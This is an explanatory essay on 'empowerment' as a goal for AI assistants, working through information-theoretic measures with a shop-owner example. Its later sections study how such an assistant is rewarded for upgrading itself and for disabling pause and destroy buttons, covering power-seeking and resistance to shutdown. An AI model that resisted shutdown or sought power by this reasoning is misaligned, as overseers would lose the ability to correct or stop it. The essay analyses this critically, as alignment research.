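# Counting Control Through an AI Assistant as Human Empowerment

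## Empowerment as a goal for AI assistants

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures how much an agent, such as an animal, robot or person, can determine what happens next through its choice of actions. It is usually measured in bits. An agent that can reliably pick any one of k outcomes has log2 k bits of empowerment, so each additional bit doubles the number of outcomes within reach. The measure began in 2005 as a general drive for artificial creatures. Several groups have since proposed it, or a similar measure, as the goal of an AI assistant. Such an assistant would act to increase the empowerment of the person it serves, without trying to work out what that person wants.

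A measure of a person's power may well include everything the person can do through a capable assistant. This is a problem for the proposal, because a high score could then mean that the person has grown stronger or only that the assistant has.

### What the measure counts

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defined empowerment as the capacity of a communication channel. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a sender puts a signal into a channel and a receiver gets a possibly garbled version out. In empowerment, the agent's actions are the signal, the world is the channel, and the situation some steps later is the received version.

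The definition needs two quantities. Mutual information is the average amount that one learns about one thing by observing another, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain it. For an action A and a later state S it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S), the entropy, is the uncertainty about the state before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does know it. Capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

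E = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions p(a) of the actions.

Suppose a panel has four buttons and each lights a different lamp, so the lamp shows which button was pressed. If someone presses all four equally often, the mutual information between button and lamp is log2 4 = 2 bits. If they press one button half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the lamps are easier to predict and the mutual information drops to about 1.79 bits. If they only ever press one button, it is zero. The capacity is 2 bits in all three cases because it depends on the panel, not on how someone uses it.

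If two of the panel's four buttons light the same lamp, the four actions have only three possible results, and capacity falls to log2 3, about 1.58 bits. Reaching that capacity requires lighting each lamp a third of the time; pressing all four buttons equally often yields only 1.5 bits. Klyubin and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent with a hundred actions and one perceived result, whose capacity is zero bits. Unreliability also lowers capacity. With two buttons and two lamps, a fault that lights the wrong lamp one time in ten reduces it from 1 bit to about 0.53.

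When actions have deterministic results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results an agent can produce. On an open grid, an agent that can stay put or step to a neighbouring cell has log2 5 bits over one step and log2 61, about 5.93, over five. A fixed box lowers the figure slightly for an agent close by, because it blocks paths. A box that the agent can push, and whose position it can perceive, raises the figure to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent now chooses where the box ends up as well as where it stands. The formula has no special term for boxes, so anything that responds to an agent's actions can add to its empowerment.

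Empowerment concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) give the example of an empowerment-maximizing agent that may prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but will not jump if the fall would break it. Klyubin and colleagues summarize the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

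In the original 2005 formulation, the channel ended at the agent's own sensors, which left a loophole. The forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes how an agent facing a mirror, or typing into a program that echoes every word, has enormous influence over what it perceives and very little over anything else. Later work mostly ends the channel at the state of the world instead.

### Why leave the person's goals out

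AI assistants are usually built to infer what a person wants and then pursue it. In an assistance game, a standard formal version of this approach, the person and the machine share a reward function (a rule that scores situations), but only the person knows it, and the machine estimates it from the person's behaviour. The estimate can be wrong. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that people pursue their own goals imperfectly. People also may not know their goals, and they change their minds. Heitzig and Potham (2025) add in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that preferences are not identifiable, meaning that observing people's behaviour cannot determine what they want.

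In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) use the example of a robot that operates four doors to show how inferring a person's goal can go wrong. The person is heading for door C, but a robot that infers goals settles on B by mistake. A robot that maximizes the person's options opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person does not fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

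Du and colleagues simulated a person hemmed in by blocks at the centre of a grid, with an assistant that could move the blocks. When the assistant tried to infer the person's goal from two candidates, one of them correct, it succeeded in every trial. It succeeded in 50 per cent of trials when every cell was a candidate, and in 55 per cent when the true goal was missing from a short list. In every failure, the assistant put a block on the cell the person wanted, and the person waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue. Maximizing empowerment succeeded in every trial, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 with correct inference. The case for ignoring goals therefore depends on the assistant not knowing them, and Du and colleagues concede that an assistant should infer goals where it can do so accurately.

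The case for giving options to a person whose goals are unknown reuses an argument that researchers first made about dangerous machines. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same means, such as resources and survival, because those means serve almost any goal. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, infer that supplying such means to a person will probably help, even if the person's goals are unknown. They draw on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal behaviour under most reward functions leads toward the larger set of possible futures. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* takes the idea furthest, arguing that a safe AI need not learn human values in detail and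 that the difference between a selfish machine and an altruistic one is whose empowerment each maximizes.

However, what holds for most reward functions may not hold for a particular person's. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have far fewer choices of holiday afterwards, but nobody wants an assistant to obstruct the decision for that reason.

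Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough horizon, their version of empowerment sets a lower bound on the person's average reward. But that average is taken over reward functions spread evenly across every state of the world, and human wants look nothing like that. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note that people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies. They construct a case in which an assistant can either give the person a board of seven working switches that matter to none of the person's possible goals and block everything else, or freeze the board and let the person reach any of four goals. Over three steps, the first option has a capacity of 9 bits and the second about 3.70, so an assistant that maximizes capacity picks the switchboard.

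That objection is a serious one against channel capacity as a goal, but a weaker one against the broader idea of helping people without guessing what they want, since one can count attainable goals instead of distinguishable states. The proposals have moved toward counting goals.

### From reachable states to attainable goals

Salge and Polani wanted a robot to maintain three channels at once: from its own actions to its own sensors, from the person's actions to the person's sensors, and from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. The assistance proposals kept mainly the second. In small worlds, Du and colleagues measure the person's empowerment as the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. Exact computation was too slow for work with real users, so there they use the variance of the end states in a handful of simulated futures. Franzmeyer and colleagues measure "choice": the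 number of states another agent can reach within a set number of steps, or the entropy of its future state, given that agent's policy (the rule by which it chooses its action in each situation). An assistant can estimate this from observation, without a simulator. The entropy version matches mutual information only where chance plays no part, because random events, such as a lamp flickering, add entropy that nobody controls.

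Myers and colleagues drop the maximum from the definition. Their "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between the person's actions and future states under the policies that the person and assistant actually follow, summed over time with later moments weighted less. This is far easier to estimate from data. It also depends on the person's habits, so the person who only ever presses one button now scores zero, no matter how good the panel is.

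Heitzig and Potham bring goals back in, though only as possibilities. For every goal the person might have, the assistant estimates the probability V that the person would attain it by trying. The person's power is then

W = log2 Σ V(g)^ζ,

with the sum running over all possible goals g and an exponent ζ greater than 1, for which they suggest 2. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log2 k bits, as before. The exponent rewards reliability. Compare a choice between two sure results with a choice between two coin tosses that have four different results among them. Channel capacity is 1 bit either way, because the result always reveals the choice. With ζ = 2 the sure results still give 1 bit, while the coin tosses give log2(4 × ¼) = 0. The measure also allows for human error, so a menu too long for the person to handle can lower the score.

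In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham derive this form from explicit axioms and discount goals that take longer to reach. They think an assistant built on it might be safer than one that maximizes an ordinary reward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, are more cautious. They compare channel capacity with goal attainment and don't claim that either is a safe objective by itself.

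### Whose power?

Suppose Mara runs a small shop, and what matters is the state of the business at the end of the month. She can reliably achieve any one of 4 outcomes alone, 16 with her bookkeeper, or 64 by giving orders to an AI assistant. Each larger set of outcomes includes the smaller ones.

| | Outcomes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided power: Mara with no helper at all | 4 | 2 |
| Fallback power: the assistant vanishes now, all else stays as it is | 16 | 4 |
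| Total power: the assistant is present and obeys | 64 | 6 |

Mara's reliance gap is her total power minus her fallback power, which is 2 bits. Because bits are logarithmic, this gap means she would lose access to 48 of her 64 outcomes without the assistant.

In a case this simple, the measures mostly agree. Channel capacity gives Mara 6 bits with the assistant at her command, and so does Heitzig and Potham's sum if each outcome is one possible goal and delay does not count. Effective empowerment could be lower. It is 3 bits for this decision if in practice Mara only ever gives eight of the orders, each equally often. This agreement does not settle whether the 6 bits should count as Mara's power or the assistant's. When Salge and Polani compute a person's empowerment, they treat the robot as part of the person's surroundings, like the pushable box on the grid, so whatever the robot does in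 response to the person counts as the person's influence. Unlike the box, however, an assistant has abilities of its own that can be improved, and it can decline to act.

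## How a measure of human power comes to include the assistant's abilities

The proposals use different formulas, but they all take the assistant's policy as given and count what the person's actions can achieve. A change in the assistant alone can therefore raise or lower Mara's score.

### The assistant's policy in the formulas

Effective empowerment, the measure in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, is the mutual information between the person's present action and a later state of the world. What happens next depends on two actions, the person's a_H and the assistant's a_R. To isolate the effect of the person's action, one averages over everything the assistant might do, weighting each of its actions by how often its policy π_R selects it:

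P(s′ | s, a_H) = Σ π_R(a_R | s) · P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), summed over the assistant's actions a_R.

Here s is the present state and s′ is the next one. The assistant no longer appears on the left-hand side, which describes a world with a single agent, the person. The assistant's skills are now part of how that world works, as the postal service is.

The assistant chooses its action based on the state, so an order can affect it only after changing the state, for example by putting a message on a screen. The assistant then responds at least one step later. Effective empowerment still counts this response because it measures an action's influence on a state a random number of steps ahead, about 100 on average if the discount factor is 0.99. If Mara types an order on Monday and the assistant has renegotiated a supply contract by Thursday, the new contract counts as an effect of her typing.

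Du and colleagues describe a person facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path and let the person walk, or it could carry the person through. They wanted an assistant that clears the path, but their formula doesn't favour clearing over carrying, because a robot that carries people to whichever spot they point at gives them as many possible end positions as a clear floor does. This choice didn't arise in their simulated grid, where the assistant could only move blocks and the person could only walk.

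In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham write a person's power in state s, the sum over possible goals introduced earlier, as

I(s) = log2 Σ C_g(s)^ζ.

A goal is a set of states that would satisfy it. C_g(s) is the person's capability to attain goal g. It equals 1 if the present state already satisfies the goal, and 0 if events have run their course without satisfying it. In every other case

C_g(s) = γ · E[C_g(s′)].

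E is the average over possible next states. This average depends on how the person acts when pursuing g and on how other people and the assistant act. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so a goal the person is certain to reach in n steps has a capability of γ^n. As before, the exponent ζ rewards reliability.

In Mara's case, the goals are the 64 possible end-of-month results, ζ is 2, and we ignore delay for now. With an obedient assistant, C is 1 for every goal and I = log2 64 = 6 bits. If the assistant's policy is to do nothing, C falls to 0 for 48 of the goals and I = log2 16 = 4 bits. What to assume when comparing against an absent assistant is a separate problem. If the bookkeeper does nothing either, C stays at 1 for only 4 goals and I = log2 4 = 2 bits. The bookkeeper's behaviour enters the average in the same way as the assistant's, so the formula doesn't distinguish human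 from artificial help.

The quality of the assistant's work also affects the result. Suppose it carries out nine orders in ten correctly, and Mara gives it only the 48 jobs that her bookkeeper cannot do. The sum is then 16 + 48 × 0.81 = 54.88, or about 5.78 bits. Speed also matters if delay is counted. With γ = 0.99 per day, Mara has 5.97 bits if every result takes one day and 5.71 if every result takes ten. If an upgrade lets a faultless assistant deliver 128 results instead of 64, Mara has 7 bits, again ignoring delay, even though she can still do only 4 things alone.

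### What makes a command count

An assistant adds to Mara's power only if its actions depend on her orders. Suppose it takes over the shop completely and can produce any of the 64 results. The figures below assume that Mara gives each order equally often.

| What the assistant does | Mutual information | I, with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out whichever order Mara gives | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| Produces the same result whatever she orders | 0 bits | 0 bits |
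| Picks a result at random whatever she orders | 0 bits | −6 bits |

The figure is negative because each goal now comes about with probability 1/64, so the sum is 64 × (1/64)² = 1/64. In Heitzig and Potham's interpretation, the person in such a case is powerless and "nature" decides everything. They think the figure for this case should be as far below zero as the figure for complete control is above it, which happens only if ζ is 2.

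Mara also has to know what her orders will do. Suppose the assistant offers her 64 unlabelled buttons, each of which reliably produces a different result. The channel capacity is 6 bits, because anyone who sees the result can tell which button she pressed. But Mara has to guess which button to press, so she gets the result she wants one time in 64, and I is −6 bits. Correct labels would raise I to 6 bits without changing the channel capacity. Salge and Polani note that a robot's response need not match the person's action, provided it is consistent. They expect people to learn from experience which response follows each action.

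Heitzig and Potham's measure takes account of what the person knows, so an assistant that maximizes it gains by making binding commitments. They prove this for one perfectly rational person who gives some probability to every action the assistant has not ruled out. The proof also assumes that the assistant can bind itself to a definite policy at the start, and that none of the person's possible goals concerns whether it does so. Under these conditions, committing to the policy it would have followed anyway never lowers the measure compared with staying silent, and usually raises it.

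The proof compares two versions of the same situation. In one, the assistant keeps its plans to itself, and in the other it commits to them. It acts identically in both, so any course of action the person takes succeeds equally often in both. But a person who knows the assistant's policy can pick the best course of action for each goal, while one who has to guess may pick a worse one. Every C is therefore at least as high with the commitment, and so is power, because it rises with every C.

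This result concerns transparency and does not by itself show that the assistant will obey. The argument for obedience is that a person can attain more goals when the assistant produces different results for different orders, so a policy of doing this scores higher. The proof also requires commitments that the assistant cannot break, which is a demanding requirement for present software.

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham had built the incentive into their model of the person, who expects the worst action that the assistant has not ruled out. They chose this assumption to encourage commitments, such as proper labels on buttons and fixed responses to spoken orders, and they acknowledge that it is not meant to be realistic. Under it, Mara would see no point in giving orders to an uncommitted assistant, because she would expect it to do whatever suited her least. The 2026 proof drops this pessimism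 but assumes she is perfectly rational.

No assistant could explain a complicated policy in full, so Heitzig and Potham also consider an assistant that has a limited number of buttons and labels each with a policy. The person presses the best button for the goal at hand, and C for each goal is the highest value that any button offers. If Mara's assistant has eight buttons with one result each, it should choose results that she cannot get otherwise. She then has 16 + 8 = 24 results, or about 4.58 bits. If the buttons only did things that her bookkeeper already does, she would still have 16 results, or 4 bits.

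The person can also give the wrong order. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants the assistant to do either A or B, chooses wrongly one time in ten, and discounts each step of delay by 1 per cent. If the assistant obeys immediately, C is 0.891 for either goal. If it asks for confirmation once and starts again whenever the answers disagree, C rises to about 0.964. Asking twice lowers C to 0.958, because the extra delay reduces it by more than the extra check raises it. Frequent mistakes can cancel out the assistant's contribution. If Mara used the assistant for everything and gave the wrong order half the time, her power would be log2(64 × ¼) = 4 bits, no more than she has with her bookkeeper.

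### Outcomes that come about anyway

Some measures of an AI system's effect on its surroundings use reachability, meaning whether a state can still come about. Reachability does not depend on who brings the state about. If Mara's assistant picks one of the 64 results at random each month, all 64 remain reachable, but the mutual information between her orders and the result is zero.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a study of bystanders, people who share a space with an assistant that serves someone else. If other agents keep every state accessible while the bystander's own actions make less and less difference, a reachability measure doesn't change, but mutual information falls. They therefore compute a bystander's effective empowerment under both the trained assistant's policy and a reference policy that acts at random,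 and call the loss under the trained policy, relative to the random one, disempowerment.

Yang and colleagues tested this in small simulated grids where the assistant could move boxes. In one set of 100 random layouts, the assistant could move any box at any time and could also freeze the bystander for three steps. The bystander lost power in 96 per cent of the layouts when the assistant had learned to infer and serve the user's goal, and in 27 per cent when it had learned to maximize the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it, while the other assistant already expected random movement. Both assistants were tested on the same layouts, so the bystander's measured power depended heavily on the policy of an assistant that was not serving the bystander.

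A plain count of end states can have the same weakness as reachability. Du and colleagues counted the final positions of both the person and the blocks in their grid. The person could not move the blocks, so any variety in the blocks' positions had to come from the assistant.

Heitzig and Potham's measure is a partial case. They call C a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility, the reward that an agent could obtain if it tried. C reflects how likely a goal is to come about when the person pursues it, but the formula does not subtract the chance that it would have come about anyway. This problem does not appear in the table of Mara's possible assistants, because the shop can end the month in only one state. Suppose instead that a goal is attained if the shop is in a given state on any day, and that the assistant ignores Mara and takes the shop through all 64 states in a fixed order,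 one a day. Every goal is then attained without her. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the sum is about 35.6, which gives Mara about 5.16 bits of power over a shop that she cannot influence, while mutual information gives zero.

Whether this can happen depends on the list of goals. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham recommended lists in which every course of events fulfils exactly one goal, a condition that excludes the daily rotation. The 2026 version requires only that every state satisfy some goal, and one of its suggested lists makes each single state a goal, which allows the rotation. Anyone who wants I to measure control has to choose goals that exclude such cases or compare C with what would happen if the person did nothing.

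### Influence over the assistant itself

One way to look for the assistant's contribution is to measure how much influence the person has over the assistant. Salge and Polani do this with the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. They call this capacity human-to-robot transfer empowerment, and it measures how far the person can determine what the robot later perceives, including the robot's own position.

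Transfer empowerment was introduced as a reward that keeps a robot where a person can affect it. A robot that maximizes only its own empowerment has no reason to stay near anyone, and it may avoid people because they are unpredictable. In one simulation, the robot switches off when the person comes too close, so the person can stop it by stepping toward it. Transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around the person at that distance. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it has a clear view, and transfer empowerment is comparatively high across most of the visible area. The person's influence in this second simulation depends on the robot's own reactions, so the robot can increase it by reacting reliably.

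In the shutdown simulation, the robot's empowerment drops in the same ring where the person's influence over it rises. Salge and Polani explain that control over a shared variable is limited, and that if one agent has all of it, the other has none. They therefore prefer to measure the person's influence on the robot, because rewarding the robot's influence on the person could lead the robot to take control from the person.

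Transfer empowerment differs from mediated control, which is the influence a person has on outcomes through commands. Suppose Mara can send any of 1,024 different messages and the assistant stores each one exactly. Her transfer empowerment, or influence over what the assistant perceives, is 10 bits, but the messages lead to only 64 different results for the shop. An assistant that repairs the till overnight may add to what she can do with her own hands even if she has no influence over it. Salge and Polani treat human empowerment and transfer empowerment as separate quantities and expect a bit of the first to be worth more than a bit of the second. The two quantities differ because perception is limited. If the person and the robot could both sense the whole environment, the quantities would be identical.

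Salge and Polani calculate both quantities with the person's whole sequence of actions fixed in advance, and the definition that Du and colleagues use also fixes it in advance. This leaves out what Mara could achieve by reading the assistant's reply and adjusting her next order, which is how people normally work with an assistant. Salge and Polani acknowledge this gap and call for a version in which agents can react along the way.

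### Why total power does not split into shares

Mara's 6 bits cannot be divided into direct control, which she exercises without the assistant, and mediated control, which she exercises through it, because this division fails even in very small examples.

Suppose that Mara can switch the shop sign on or off herself, or tell the assistant to do it. She has one bit of power over the sign, and she would still have it if only one of these routes were available. Now suppose that the shop has a safe with two locks. Mara holds one key and the assistant holds the other, which it turns when she asks. She again has one bit, since she decides whether the safe opens, but she would lose it if either of them could no longer turn their key.

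| Mara's power | Sign | Safe | Whole shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 1 bit | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| Through the assistant only | 1 bit | 0 bits | 6 bits |
| With both routes | 1 bit | 1 bit | 6 bits |

In the whole-shop column, the assistant alone gives Mara 6 bits because it can deliver every result that she and her bookkeeper can, and 48 more. Crediting each route with what it provides alone gives totals of 2 bits for the sign, 0 for the safe and 10 for the shop. Crediting each route with what Mara would lose without it gives totals of 0, 2 and 2 bits. Neither method's total matches her actual power in any of the three cases.

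The safe is the more troublesome example because Mara and the assistant can each be counted as having one full bit of control over the same yes-or-no outcome. This happens when the measure treats the other party's policy as fixed. If the assistant's policy is to turn its key on request, Mara's choice determines whether the safe opens. If Mara's policy is to turn her key every evening, the assistant's choice determines it. Salge and Polani's point that control is limited applies to a variable that one party can set regardless of the other, which neither Mara nor the assistant can do with the safe.

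Heitzig and Potham mention that one could assign power to a group of people as a whole, based on the goals its members can attain together. Extending this idea to Mara and her assistant would give the pair one bit for the safe and avoid counting it twice, but it would no longer show how much of that bit is Mara's.

The Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory, divides a joint result by averaging what each contributor adds over all the orders in which the contributors could join. It gives each route half a bit for the sign and half a bit for the safe. For the shop, it gives 4 bits to the assistant and 2 to everything else. These shares add up to the total, but the division is the same for the sign and the safe, even though losing the assistant would leave Mara's control of the sign intact and end her control of the safe.

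The reliance gap, which is 2 bits for Mara, avoids the problem because it compares two totals and assigns no shares. She may also be using the assistant for the results counted in the other 4 bits, so those bits may not all be direct control in practice.

The same difficulty arose in an experiment with real users. Du and colleagues had 20 people play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site, with a software copilot that could change their inputs. The researchers trained one version of the copilot with a bonus for the variance of the lander's final positions, which they used as a stand-in for empowerment. The player and the copilot steered the same craft, so the bonus applied to the two of them together. Players landed successfully in 33 per cent of attempts with this copilot and 17 per cent with one trained without the bonus. They also gave it a higher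 average rating for whether they had sufficient control, 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Some players said the copilot made the craft steadier but left them less control over the sideways thrusters. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover instead of landing.

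## Why the assistant is rewarded for gaining power and avoiding shutdown

Mara can only get her assistant to do what it is able to do. An assistant that maximizes her total power is therefore rewarded for extending its own abilities and loses reward when someone switches it off, even if it doesn't value power or survival for their own sake.

### The assistant's abilities as a ceiling

Suppose that Mara influences the shop only by giving orders. Her order C affects the assistant's action A, the action affects the end-of-month result S, and the order has no other route to the result. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, holds that no step in such a chain can add information about what came before it. So

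I(C; S) ≤ I(A; S) and I(C; S) ≤ I(C; A).

Here I(C; S) is Mara's mediated control, the information that the result carries about her order. It is at most the information that the result carries about the assistant's action, which is at most the assistant's own empowerment. It is also at most the information that the assistant's action carries about the order, which depends on how many different orders she can communicate to the assistant.

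Suppose again that Mara can send 1,024 distinguishable messages (10 bits) and the assistant can produce 64 results (6 bits). The smaller figure limits her total power, so longer or clearer orders would not increase it. If the assistant upgrades itself and can produce 256 results, her total power rises to 8 bits, still within the 10 bits her messages allow. Her fallback power stays at 4 bits because she and the bookkeeper can still produce only 16 results without the assistant. Her reliance gap therefore doubles from 2 bits to 4.

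Further upgrades are rewarded in the same way until the assistant can produce 1,024 results. After that, the limit is the number of different messages she can send, and the assistant would gain more by improving communication. Written orders rarely impose such a limit for long, since there are about 2^94 possible strings of just twenty letters.

The ceiling also applies to Heitzig and Potham's measure, which counts attainable goals. At best, an order makes the assistant act in the way that best serves a goal. So if Mara can pursue a goal only through orders, her capability to attain it is no higher than the assistant's would be if it pursued the goal itself. This holds for every goal, so it also holds for the sum over all goals.

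If Mara also acts directly, she and the assistant may achieve results that it could not achieve alone, as with the safe that needs both their keys. Helping her do more herself then raises her total power. In the shop, it would do so only if she learned to do something outside the assistant's 64 results.

Her mistakes can also limit her power. Heitzig and Potham model a person who, faced with k options, picks the intended one with probability b/(b + k − 1), where a larger b means more careful choosing. With ζ = 2, the person's power is highest when the menu has about b − 1 options. If b is 65, a menu of 64 results gives Mara about 4.0 bits and a menu of 256 gives her only 3.4, so an assistant with 256 results to offer should not list them all at once. It could instead ask four questions with four answers each. She would then get the result she intended about 83 per cent of the time and have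 about 7.5 bits, if delay does not count. Three such questions, enough for 64 results, would give her 5.6 bits, so the upgrade is still worth almost 2 bits when the assistant asks this way.

Jacob Cannell accepts this consequence in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He thinks an early artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or surpasses people across most tasks, would probably serve human empowerment best by investing in improving itself. He expects upgrading the machine to remain easier than upgrading people until people can run as software and be upgraded in the same way.

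Heitzig and Potham's objective does make an assistant careful about how it upgrades itself. In the simplest case, with one person and with two of their parameters multiplying to 1, each moment contributes −2^(−I) to the assistant's score, where I is the person's power in bits. The score is a penalty that shrinks toward zero as power grows, and each lost bit doubles it. Suppose that Mara's assistant could attempt the upgrade to 256 results, but that a failed attempt would destroy it and leave her permanently with 4 bits. If r is the chance of failure, the attempt pays when

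(1 − r)/256 + r/16 < 1/64,

which means r < 1/5. An assistant that maximized her average number of bits would accept any risk below 1/2. Caution of this kind excludes some reckless upgrades but does nothing to discourage safe ones. Heitzig and Potham convert the long-run total back into bits, so a safe and permanent gain of 2 bits counts as 2 bits whether Mara starts with 6 or with 60.

### Power-seeking in general

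The hypothesis of instrumental convergence usually concerns machines with goals of their own. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave it a formal theory. In the paper's model, an agent moves between states, receives a reward in each, and always follows the best possible policy for its reward function. The paper defines a state's power as the reward the agent could obtain from that state onward, averaged over many possible reward functions. This excludes the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it.

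If rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave, such as being switched off, has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

Franzmeyer and colleagues draw on the main theorem, which relies on swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and settle in one of three other states, and only its final state matters. For any reward function that ranks shutdown highest, swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of the other states makes staying on optimal, and there are three such swaps. If the rewards for all four states come from the same distribution, shutdown is optimal only a quarter of the time. Turner and colleagues prove that similar symmetries occur in many environments where the agent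 can be shut down.

The theorem concerns perfectly optimal agents, and Turner and colleagues leave its extension to trained systems for later work. Its measure of power also depends on which reward functions one averages over. If every one of them rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would count as the most powerful state. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) calls this dependence the known weak point of such theorems, citing critiques by David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney.

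An assistant built to empower Mara has one particular reward function, so a theorem about most reward functions cannot establish what it will do. The argument from the ceiling can, because it starts from the assistant's actual reward. That reward is lower when the assistant is shut down, because Mara then has 4 bits instead of 6.

### The pause button and the destroy button

Mara would also lose some control if she could not switch the assistant off, and a measure of her power should count that control. In Proposition 10 of their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham analyse a small model in which they weigh the two considerations against each other.

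The model has two parts that run in parallel. In one, a person pursues various goals with or without a robot's help, and has y bits of power when the robot is active and x bits when it is not. The difference, d = y − x, is the reliance gap. The other part has two buttons, one that lets the person pause and restart the robot and one that lets the person destroy it permanently. An active robot can disable or re-enable either button. The person's possible goals include having the robot paused or not, and destroyed or not. Each working button therefore gives the person one more yes-or-no choice, worth one bit.

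| State of the robot | The person's power |
|---|---|
| Active, no button works | y |
| Active, pause button works | y + 1 |
| Active, both buttons work | y + 2 |
| Paused, pause button works | x + 1 |
| Paused, both buttons work | x + 2 |
| Destroyed | x |

The robot expects the person to have it paused at the next step with probability p, whether or not it is paused now, and to destroy it at any given step with probability q. With the destroy button disabled, it therefore spends a share p of its time paused in the long run. The robot discounts each further step by a factor γ and always takes the best action. It settles on one of three policies: disable both buttons, leave only the pause button working, or leave both working.

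For a person with a great deal of power, Heitzig and Potham find that allowing pauses beats disabling both buttons roughly when

p · γ · d < 1.

A working pause button adds one bit all the time. Pauses take away d bits for a share p of the time. The factor γ appears because the earliest possible pause is one step away. The robot leaves the button working if the bit it adds is worth more than the bits that pauses take away.

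Destruction causes a permanent loss of d bits, so the robot accepts a much lower chance of it. If it expects nobody to pause it, it leaves the destroy button working only when qγ(1 + d) < 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and d = 10, q must be below about 0.0009 per step. Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most parameter values the robot will disable the destroy button. It will leave the pause button working unless p, q or the reliance gap is too large.

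They also solve one case numerically, with 100 bits when the robot is active, 90 when it is not, and γ = 0.99. If q is not negligible, the robot allows pauses but not destruction when p is below about 1/11. A robot that expected to be paused more than about 9 per cent of the time would disable the pause button.

This figure depends on a step in the proof that does not match the paper's stated objective. In that objective, each moment contributes −2^(−I) when the two relevant parameters multiply to 1. The proof instead uses −1/I, which is a power of I rather than an exponential. If a pause lowers power from 101 bits to 91, 1/I grows by about 11 per cent, while 2^(−I) grows 1,024-fold.

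The published limit does follow from the penalty 1/I. Allowing pauses is then better if

(1 − γp)/101 + γp/91 < 1/100,

which gives p < 0.092, or about 1/11. With the stated penalty, the same comparison reads

(1 − γp) · 2^−(y+1) + γp · 2^−(x+1) < 2^−y.

Multiplying both sides by 2^(y+1) gives (1 − γp) + γp · 2^d < 2, and therefore

p · γ · (2^d − 1) < 1.

With d = 10, the limit on p falls from about 0.09 to about 0.001, so the robot would disable the pause button if it expected to be paused for more than about one step in a thousand. For the destroy button, again assuming no pauses, the limit on q falls from about 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 400,000 per step.

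| Reliance gap, with γ = 0.99 | Limit on p if pγd < 1 | Limit on p if pγ(2^d − 1) < 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits (Mara now) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 4 bits (Mara after the upgrade) | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 10 bits (Heitzig and Potham's case) | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The middle column uses the approximate rule, so it gives 0.10 where the numerical solution gives 1/11. The rule is even less accurate for someone with as little power as Mara.

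The mismatch may come from the 2025 paper, in which Heitzig and Potham define the reward as 2^W raised to an exponent, where W is the person's power in bits. This makes the reward exponential in W. Replacing 2^W with W but keeping the exponent would produce the expression in the proof.

Other parameter values change the limit but seldom make the published rule correct. If the two parameters multiply to a, the condition becomes pγ(2^(ad) − 1) < 2^a − 1. This approaches pγd < 1 only as a approaches zero, when the assistant is almost indifferent to an uneven distribution of power over time. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham recommended values that put a above 1. Their simulation used a = 1.1, which makes the limit about 0.0006 for a 10-bit gap.

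The qualitative conclusion still holds after the correction. The robot allows pauses when they are rare or when the person depends on it little, and it allows pauses of any frequency if the gap is at most one bit. But its tolerance now shrinks exponentially as the gap grows, and the gap grows with the assistant's abilities. At present, Mara's assistant would accept being paused about a third of the time. After the upgrade to 256 results, which changes its usefulness but not its objective, it would accept being paused for about one step in fifteen.

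A 10-bit gap means that the person can attain about a thousand times as many goals with the assistant as without it. That is also plausible for a machine that can do most kinds of skilled work.

In the model, the person's only reason to press the pause button is to have the robot paused. An active robot always adds d bits, so it never makes a mistake that a pause would stop. But people want a pause button mainly in case the machine goes wrong. If the robot allowed for that possibility, some pauses would raise the person's power and the limit on p would be higher. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the system assume that it may fail or become harmful.

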